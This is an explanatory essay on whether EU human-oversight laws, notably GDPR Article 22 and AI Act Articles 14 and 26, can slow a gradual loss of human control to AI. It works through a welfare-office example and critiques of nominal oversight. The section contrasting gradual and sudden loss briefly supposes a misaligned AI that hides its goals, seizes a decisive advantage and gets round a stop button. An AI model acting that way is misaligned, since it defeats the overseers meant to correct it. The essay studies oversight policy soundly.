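# Do human-oversight laws protect against a gradual loss of control to AI?

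## What oversight laws require, and what a gradual loss of control would be

Human-oversight laws require organisations to have a person monitor, review, override or stop an AI system or its decisions. Two of the best known are European Union laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 restricts decisions that machines make about people with no human involved. The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and makes human oversight a condition of selling and using the riskier ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries that already enforce similar but less specific duties.

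Lawmakers wrote these rules to prevent harm from wrong decisions that nobody with the authority to correct them has checked, such as when a bank's software rejects a loan because of an error in a file, or a face-recognition match sends the police to the wrong door. Some AI researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, a gradual loss of control in which companies, governments and individuals hand one task after another to AI, because each handover benefits them, until people no longer steer the economy, the culture or the state. This could happen without a wrong decision at any step.

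Whether the laws have any purchase on that process depends on their detail, and on how exactly people would lose control.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives every person a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The right therefore covers only decisions about individuals in which no human took part. The law's preamble, which explains the law but is not binding by itself, gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention (DATUREX, *Recital 71*).

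An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, *Article 22* requires the controller (the body that decides why and how the data is processed) at least to provide human intervention if the person asks for it, and to let them give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore restricts automated decisions before they are made and offers a kind of appeal afterwards, which takes place only if the affected person asks for it.

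Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer reads a computed score, weighs it and makes the decision, that decision normally falls outside the article. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held in its Schufa judgment of December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 with its own provisions, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records. Under *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Andrews's trade-press article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that under the EU rule, too, the human involvement has to be meaningful.

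The purpose given in Recital 71 is mostly accuracy and equal treatment. Controllers should correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low, and prevent discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, political opinion or health. The commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* also connects the article with human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". This is the closest thing in the GDPR to an objection to rule by machines as such. But the protection applies to individuals, one decision at a time, and a person can waive much of it by consenting.

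Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would have weakened it, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital-rights campaigners. A compromise draft among the member states dropped that part. As of July 2026, the Council and the European Parliament had not yet decided on the package, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

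### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act makes human oversight a product requirement. The Commission's April 2021 proposal already contained an Article 14 on human oversight (Griesel and Matschak, 2025, *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*). The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. Legislators postponed these duties in 2026, before they had taken full effect.

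The Act splits the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own activities. If a hospital buys diagnostic software, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies, can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to fit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. Suppose the system ranks job applicants and a recruiter has the task of overseeing it. The provider must supply it in such a way that the recruiter can:

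- understand what the ranking can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results;
- stay aware of the human tendency to rely on the ranking automatically, or too much;
- interpret the ranking correctly, with whatever explanatory tools are available;
- decide in a particular case not to use the ranking, or disregard, override or reverse it;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

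The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list. The list describes abilities, so a recruiter who has all five but never overrules the software does not breach Article 14.

The second item concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The drafters singled out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, an arrangement that puts those decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. They evidently expected that people in this position would often approve the machine's answer without scrutiny. But the provider only has to make it possible for overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it.

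Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "effectively" requires either, including when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. They describe two ways an auditor might check. The auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. Or the auditor could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether they catch its errors. Langer and colleagues think the checklist is cheap but could lead auditors to certify oversight that does not work. They think the experiment would show what works, but many firms could not afford it and its results might not carry over from one workplace to another. Their position paper dates from 2025, when the standards bodies were still drafting the norms meant to fill this gap.

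The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by face or another bodily feature. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, because an incorrect match has serious consequences for the person concerned (*Recital 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

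The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the supervisory authority without undue delay and suspend its use. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, and tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

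Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own resources. Article 26 does not specify a number of cases per overseer or a minimum time per case. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal analysis of the oversight provisions, identifies gaps in the Act, including the lack of rules on the duration of oversight and on oversight by the organisation as a whole.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

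Writers on AI governance distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human in command, people decide whether and how the organisation uses the system.

The EU provisions combine these kinds of oversight. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match puts humans in the loop, while the stop button is for a human on the loop. Article 22 of the GDPR encourages organisations to keep a human in the loop, because its restriction does not apply when a person makes a meaningful decision. Where an exception based on contract or consent allows full automation, organisations must involve a person on request.

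Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act give people command over AI only in limited ways. An overseer can decline to use a system "in any particular situation", and a deployer must suspend use of a system that turns out to be dangerous. Neither article requires anyone to consider whether a function should be handed to AI in the first place, or how many already have been.

### Which harms the drafters had in mind

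The aim of human oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may arise when someone uses a high-risk system for its intended purpose or misuses it in a foreseeable way. The Act opens with the same three concerns, and an amending regulation from the Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) describes the Act as a measure to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting all three.

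Much of the specialised literature holds that human oversight exists to preserve human autonomy, in the sense of self-determination, and the EU's non-binding Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of 2019 made the same connection. Corrêa and colleagues note that the legislators left autonomy out of Article 14. They draw three other purposes from the literature, all of which they relate to fairness. People can catch a system's errors and biases, and they can answer for outcomes, which matters because a machine has no legal liability. People can also bring empathy to a case, as when a teacher finds out that a failing pupil has a learning disability and changes the form of the exam. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act puts these aspirations only partly into practice.

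They set out to study fairness, so it is unsurprising that they found purposes related to it, and scholarly literature is weaker evidence of what legislators intended than the legislators' own words. But those words support the same conclusion, since the examples in the two preambles are a refused loan, a recruiting process without people and a false biometric match.

Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights that arise from a single system, in its intended use or foreseeable misuse. A loss of collective control might seem to be such a risk, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity and includes a right to vote in European and municipal elections. But if ten thousand systems each respect the rights of the people they deal with, each meets the standard, regardless of their combined effect.

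The legislators who wrote the EU AI Act did consider loss of control. Recital 110, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, alongside chemical and biological weapons. Those risks fall under separate duties for the companies that develop the models. The oversight provisions also address control, but of individual systems. Under Recital 73, a high-risk system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. Both recitals address AI systems that depart from what people want of them.

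### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

The worry about gradual disempowerment does not depend on any such departure. Its best-known statement is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), a paper by six researchers from universities, a British government research agency and several independent institutes. They apply the word "alignment", which AI researchers mostly use for machines, to institutions as well. By their definition, an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. They do not assume that today's institutions are just or satisfy everyone. Their argument has six steps.

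1. Large systems such as markets and governments currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. One is deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the outcomes can drift away from what people want.
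4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did, and so widen the drift.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power can buy influence over regulation, for example, and favourable regulation brings more economic power.
6. If several systems drift at once, people would probably end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the extreme they could not secure their own survival, which makes the result an existential catastrophe.

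The argument depends mostly on the distinction in its second step, between explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying from its rival. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit alignment more important, and also harder to see because nobody has ever lived without it.

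Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers, baristas and countless others keep up a long chain of production, most of them out of self-interest. Nobody voted for this chain and no official directs it. It serves coffee drinkers because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do work that others will pay for. According to the paper, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and around 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, then by default the money stops flowing mainly to workers, and producers have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this picture is simplified and leaves out monopolies and pollution, among other things.

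Suppose every AI system in the coffee chain has a well-trained overseer with a stop button. One checks the software that sets the shipping routes, another the software that hires the remaining staff, and a third the credit model that lends to the farms. They all do their jobs properly, nobody suffers discrimination, and no shipment goes astray. A coffee drinker who has lost a job, and cannot find another because AI does that work too, is still no better able to pay for coffee. The overseers themselves have jobs, but it is unclear whether there could be enough of them to matter.

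For the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil. Political scientists call these rentier states, because their governments get much of their income from selling a resource and comparatively little from taxing citizens. Such governments can be more independent of the population. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become similarly independent wherever taxes on AI profits replace taxes on human work. Elections might go on as before, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring them. The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, runs into their fifth claim, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them.

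This evidence is uneven. Governments and firms have almost certainly depended on human work, and oil states show what happens when one part of that dependence weakens. But oil states still have human clerks, police and soldiers who can delay or refuse orders, so the claim about what happens when nearly all of the dependence is gone is an extrapolation. Kulveit and colleagues could hardly offer direct evidence for it, since by their own account no society has ever lacked this dependence.

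### The difference from a sudden takeover

In the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people and institutions respond to ordinary incentives. A firm delegates its purchasing to AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry automates its casework because its budget is tight. The scenario assumes no jump in AI capabilities and no plot by AI systems or anyone else. Most writing about catastrophic loss of control to AI describes a faster process, usually one in which capabilities rise sharply and a system whose goals differ from its makers' hides this for a while, then tries to seize a decisive advantage.

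In a sudden takeover, a machine misbehaves, so a person with a stop button is the right kind of defence, even if a clever enough system might get round it. Under Article 14, overseers are to look for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but a gradual loss of control might produce none. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift out of human control while each AI system faithfully does what it was told, and that the usual measures may look good, with growth up and crime down. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. An overseer who asks only whether each decision was correct and fair could approve every decision that leads to either.

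A law that requires a person at a given point stops an organisation from removing people from that point altogether, whatever the legislators' motive was. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions in their list of possible responses, but they expect measures of that type to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The value of a stopgap depends on how long it lasts and how much it covers.

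Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, and aggregate delegation is the share of a whole function, firm or society that people have handed over. Slowing a gradual loss of control means keeping aggregate delegation lower at a given date than it would otherwise have been, or keeping institutions dependent on people for longer. Legislators designed the duty to place a competent person over a particular AI system to prevent unsafe, mistaken or discriminatory outcomes. The question is whether that duty can slow a gradual loss of control when every system involved works as intended.

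## The case that oversight duties slow the handover of decisions

The argument that oversight duties can slow the handover of decisions rests on what an organisation has to keep, pay for and record because the law requires a person. It does not depend on overseers catching mistakes, since a system that works as intended makes few of them. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give nine reasons why policymakers might require a person, of which correcting errors is only the most obvious. A required person can also slow automated decisions down, preserve a job, answer for the outcome, or take over when the machine fails. They point out that a regulator may want someone there even if that makes the process less accurate.

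These reasons and the arguments of Kulveit and colleagues together give five ways an oversight duty could slow delegation. The example of a welfare office that buys software to assess families' applications for aid can illustrate all five.

### The authority to refuse

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to reverse the software's output, so officials remain between a minister's instruction and a family's payment. Suppose a government orders the office to stop aid to districts that voted against the government. Software would carry out the order immediately, while officials could refuse it, delay it or tell a journalist. This discretion is part of the implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and an oversight duty preserves some of it even if officials almost never use it.

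Delegation also differs from disempowerment in that people can take decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats accumulated delegation as one possible route to catastrophe, but it defines disempowerment as a permanent loss of people's practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By that definition, a society can hand over many decisions and remain in control, as long as its people keep that ability.

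Officials must also feel able to use their authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Some overseers have no authority. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

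### The price of a review

A duty to review reduces what an organisation saves by automating, because it has to pay people to do the reviews. Some handovers then stop being worthwhile, and others are delayed until the software is cheaper or better. Crootof and colleagues call this the friction role. Their example is high-frequency trading, where a regulator could remove much of the advantage of speed by requiring a person to approve each trade.

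An oversight duty slows automation more when each review takes longer. Suppose the welfare office receives 200,000 applications a year and officials used to spend 45 minutes on each. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is work for about 94 people. Full automation would remove all 94 posts. If the law requires a person to review each case and the review takes six minutes, the office still needs 12 or 13 people and saves more than 80 posts. If the review takes half an hour, the office needs about 63 people and saves only a third of its posts, and those savings must also cover the software. Article 26 sets no minimum review time, so the duty could slow automation a lot or very little.

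Lawmakers cannot slow the handover of decisions to AI further simply by requiring more approvals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may approve them by rule of thumb. It proposes adding deliberate "cognitive friction" to the overseer's interface, so that people have to think before they confirm.

### Staff who still know the work

Because the AI Act requires overseers to be competent, the office has a reason to keep hiring and training people who can assess a family's circumstances. Without such a reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to stop early, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it and individuals have less reason to learn it, so human skill declines before machines do all of the work. An office that has kept its skilled staff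 can take the work back if the supplier goes bankrupt or if voters elect a government that wants people to make these decisions again.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes what happens without this protection. As people delegate more, they lose the capacity to contest what the systems do, and the loss becomes irreversible. The protection may itself weaken, though. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI degrades the abilities that oversight requires. On their account, an official who has spent ten years confirming the software's proposals may no longer be able to assess a family without it, so the duty to appoint a competent person preserves competence only if the person keeps practising. They want developers and organisations to design against this loss of skill.

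### A name and a record

An organisation that has to assign oversight to particular people and keep logs leaves evidence. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends that systems record both the action they proposed and the action the responsible person took. A family that the office wrongly turned down could use such a record to find out whether anyone examined its case and what that person knew. A court could then hold someone liable. The more decisions the office automates, the more claims it risks, so its managers have a reason to limit automation. Crootof and colleagues add that some people delegate hard decisions to avoid blame, and that this motive weakens if a person remains answerable.

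Liability slows delegation only when it reaches the people who decide to delegate. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The crew did not know which station was steering the ship, and the notice on the screen was too small for the helmsmen to spot. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same navigation system to its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends that the law assign responsibility according to how an organisation has set up its human oversight, because the failures are often outside the overseer's control. Such a rule would place more of the liability on the organisation.

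### A default that later laws can extend

Article 22 of the GDPR allows decisions with serious effects on a person to be fully automated only as an exception. Regulators, courts and compliance departments build their procedures around that rule. A later parliament that wants to protect more decisions can widen an existing rule, which is easier than inventing one after the staff who made those decisions have gone. The EU has added to its rules in this way. *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) lists the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Workers Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, as laws that mandate human oversight.

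A government can also bring people back into decisions it has automated. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit later found errors in 93 per cent of those cases. After a class-action lawsuit, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

Legislators can weaken a default as well as extend it. In 2026 they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The core requirements are unchanged, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. But organisations have gained 16 months to automate the listed uses before the oversight duties apply, and staff who leave in that time may not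 come back.

### What serious compliance would involve

For high-risk uses, AESIA's guide usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It advises against letting the system act first and having a person reverse mistakes afterwards, because damage to someone's rights can be hard to undo. This advice goes further than Article 14. In one of the guide's two examples, a system for granting aid to families, an official goes through the applications one by one and sets the final amount.

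AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, for test environments only. The software deliberately proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the office checks whether the official notices. Officials receive training and must pass an assessment, and the office needs a plan for restoring the service after a shutdown. The guide ends with 32 items of documentation for the provider and the deployer to prepare.

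The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) concentrates on working conditions. It recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and rest periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. It also recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and that their employer regularly test how well they decide without the system's help. Two people should independently review decisions with legal effects. The organisation should record and analyse every override, and audit a sample of the logs, such as a tenth.

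For the welfare office, a second independent reviewer would double the staffing. Reviewing each application twice would take 25 people at six minutes per review and 125 at half an hour, which is more than the office employed before it bought the software. Oversight at that standard would make most of the handover pointless as a way of saving money. But companies can lawfully do much less, because AESIA's guide is advice and the EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves. Neither body set out to slow automation.

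### Why Kulveit and colleagues call such rules stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues group mandatory human oversight with limits on AI autonomy in particular fields and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. They also suggest progressive taxes on revenue from AI, partly to subsidise human participation in key sectors, and cultural norms that oppose overly autonomous AI.

They expect these measures to give up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Companies may face strong pressure to delegate "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Rules that only some countries adopt would be much less effective, because the most powerful economies might then be the ones whose people have the least influence. The measures would therefore need international coordination to succeed, while the pressure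 against coordination grows. They therefore expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, though possibly important steps towards something more robust.

Their point about incentives applies most strongly to the time a review takes. Two half-hour reviews would slow the welfare office a great deal and give it a strong reason to cheat. A six-minute review would slow it very little, so hardly anyone would bother to evade it. The authority to refuse, the record and the legal default take less effort to maintain, so they may outlast a long review, provided that overseers still have enough time to use them.

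A delay is useful only if people use it, and Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They want statistics on AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, on the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and on how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. They also want to know whether there are thresholds beyond which people cannot recover their influence. Other work would strengthen institutions through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue faithfully for the people they represent, and ways of keeping institutions responsive once they no longer need human labour. The underlying research problem, which they call "ecosystem alignment", is how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests.

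That programme could easily take decades, while a six-minute review might delay a handover by a few years at most. A delay is worth more now than later, because voters and workers would have to push these reforms through, and they have more leverage while governments still depend on income tax and human officials. Oversight records could also help with the measurement, since they show what the machine proposed and what the person decided. But deployers may delete the logs after six months, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to add them up.

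### Whether delegation simply moves elsewhere

Even if oversight duties slow the handover of decisions in the welfare office, the government might spend its money and engineers on automating procurement instead. A company that has to supervise its hiring software closely might automate pricing and logistics, where it has no such duty. About as many decisions would then be handed to AI overall as before, but in different areas.

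Oversight duties probably do shift some delegation to decisions the law doesn't cover, but there is reason to doubt that this cancels the whole effect. If pricing software already pays for itself, a company will buy it whatever the law requires for hiring, because a hiring rule doesn't make pricing software more profitable. Delegation shifts when the two projects compete for scarce resources, such as engineers or capital, and delaying the hiring project frees those resources for pricing.

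An organisation could also relabel an automated decision as a recommendation that a person signs. The EDPS proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft AI Act guidelines of May 2026, a provider could not take a system out of the high-risk class merely by adding human oversight, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. General-use chatbots and AI agents could also fall into that class unless their documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses.

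Supporters of the mandates can also argue that human control matters more in some functions than in others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that growing automation reduces people's direct control over specific decisions, and emphasizes keeping control of pivotal ones. The Act's high-risk list includes policing, migration and justice, where a person's ability to refuse an order protects others most directly. If delegation moves from those functions to warehouse logistics, people keep control that is valuable.

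The case is weaker for the economy. Most paid work is not on the high-risk list, so firms could automate it while police officers and judges remained human. People who lost that work would then depend on the state for a living, which Kulveit and colleagues warn against.

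## The case that oversight turns into a formality

Suppose the welfare office obeys the law and has an official review each of its 200,000 applications, but the reviews shrink from six minutes to one. Two people can then do work that once took 94. The files still show that an official approved every payment, but the families receive whatever the software proposed. This is nominal oversight, which exists on paper but does not change outcomes. Critics of oversight duties think this is the usual result. They blame limited human attention as much as employers' cost-cutting, and they argue that the appearance of control makes it easier to automate.

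### Green's survey of 41 policies

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 documents from around the world that tell public bodies how people should oversee algorithms. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and followed leads in academic articles and news stories. The collection includes 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of American software. One kind predicts whether criminal defendants will be arrested again. The other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

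Green sorted the policies by the phrase each relies on. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green's sample is not representative. He looked only for documents that mention human involvement, so he cannot say how many AI laws leave it out, and he picked the two kinds of software because they were notorious. Many of the laws also copy the GDPR's wording, so the 41 documents amount to versions of a few templates. These limits barely weaken his argument, which is about whether the templates work.

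He thinks none of them do, because people cannot perform the oversight the documents require. A ban on "solely" automated decisions does not cover most of the public uses that cause outcry, such as criminal sentencing, because an official already makes the final decision. Where the ban would apply, an agency can avoid it by having someone sign off on the decision. The right to ask for a human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and are able to make the effort, and by then the decision has already harmed them.

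Rules that rely on discretion assume that officials can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, but Green cites experiments and field studies in which people mostly could not. Documents that call for "meaningful" involvement imply that overseers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of deferring to its answer. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on much the same conditions. But American judges can already disagree with the algorithms they use, and Green finds that this has not improved outcomes. Explanations of how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

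Some of the guidance also gives agencies an odd incentive to overrule their algorithms. European and British data protection authorities warn that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions may count as solely automated. An agency can therefore show that its oversight is meaningful by overruling the algorithm regularly. Green replies that if officials have to overrule an algorithm often, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

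Green also objects that oversight requirements make faulty systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's errors and biases, and about whether using it was compatible with due process. It ruled that judges could consult the score as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of the concerns raised about it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score isn't allowed to change a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it, and if it is, the court's doubts still stand.

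*Loomis* is good evidence that having a person involved can settle a dispute over whether to use an algorithm. It does not show how many agencies would have gone without algorithms if they could not have pointed to human oversight. Green does not compare places with and without oversight rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The irony of automation

The difficulty long predates machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, then asks the person to check the machine. Because the machine takes the routine cases, the operator loses practice and loses track of what the system is doing, but still has to handle the rare cases in which the machine fails, which are often the hardest. Better automation therefore leaves the operator less prepared when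 it breaks down. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Green adds that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is good is harder than making a prediction oneself, so overseers end up with a harder job than the one they lost. Jones, who studies technology law at Georgetown University, has written of the "ironies of automation law", which she thinks policymakers could avoid by treating people and machines as interdependent.

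In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues extended Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Suppose the welfare office replaces its software with an agent that requests tax records, writes to families, and calculates and schedules payments, asking an official for permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the official's ability to oversee the agent declines in stages.

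Oversight starts to become a formality when an AI agent asks for permission so often that the official stops reading its requests closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. To review them properly, the official would have to follow the agent's reasoning, the tools it chose and its exchanges with other software, which appear faster than anyone can read them.

The official then loses what researchers call situation awareness, the grasp of what a system is doing and why. People gain this awareness as they carry out a task, but they have to make a deliberate effort to get it when they watch a machine do the work. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of experienced programmers supervising coding agents. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

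Over months or years the official also loses the skill to assess families unaided, and new recruits may never acquire it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further possibility, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including whether users approve what the system did. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output of that kind, which is harder to review properly.

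The evidence for these stages is uneven. Researchers have documented automation bias and loss of awareness for decades, in several fields. The findings on AI agents are recent and come largely from programmers, many describing their own experience. The training loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call potential. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the plan is still running. That distinction is fair but applies less to an official who approves one payment at a time.

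### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a reason to expect that naming an overseer and logging decisions will make managers less careful about what they automate, although in theory these measures should make them more careful. When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it. Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

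Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost its cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the faulty pipe that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

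Green describes a similar case with AI. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, whose department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time but had chosen to use it.

If the welfare office's software underpays a thousand families, its log will show the names of the two officials who approved the payments, but it may not show the managers who set the pace at one minute per case. Automation may even become less risky for those managers, because they can blame the officials.

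Elish works from a few accidents and the press coverage of them, so she cannot show how often the blame falls on the human overseer. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island stressed human failures, but it also recommended that the industry pay more attention to how control rooms present information to operators. A serious inquiry can look past the overseer, but a family disputing one payment is unlikely to get such an inquiry.

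### Why lawmakers keep adding a person

Human overseers often fail, yet legislators keep requiring them. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, attributes this to a mistake it calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after an engineers' abbreviation for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators notice that algorithms are rigid or biased, recall that people are flexible and can be fair, and add a person to supply what the algorithm lacks. But combining a person with a machine creates problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias, and the law rarely takes them into account.

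Laws can also reward organisations for adding a person who does very little. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say that there was a "human in the loop" and do nothing more. The paper compares such claims to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

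Some legislators have reached the same conclusion. On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses, published a report on AI regulation. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the report's statement that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee was concerned that reviewers may lack the information or independence to scrutinise the AI's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act in the time available.

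### A handover that looks like human control

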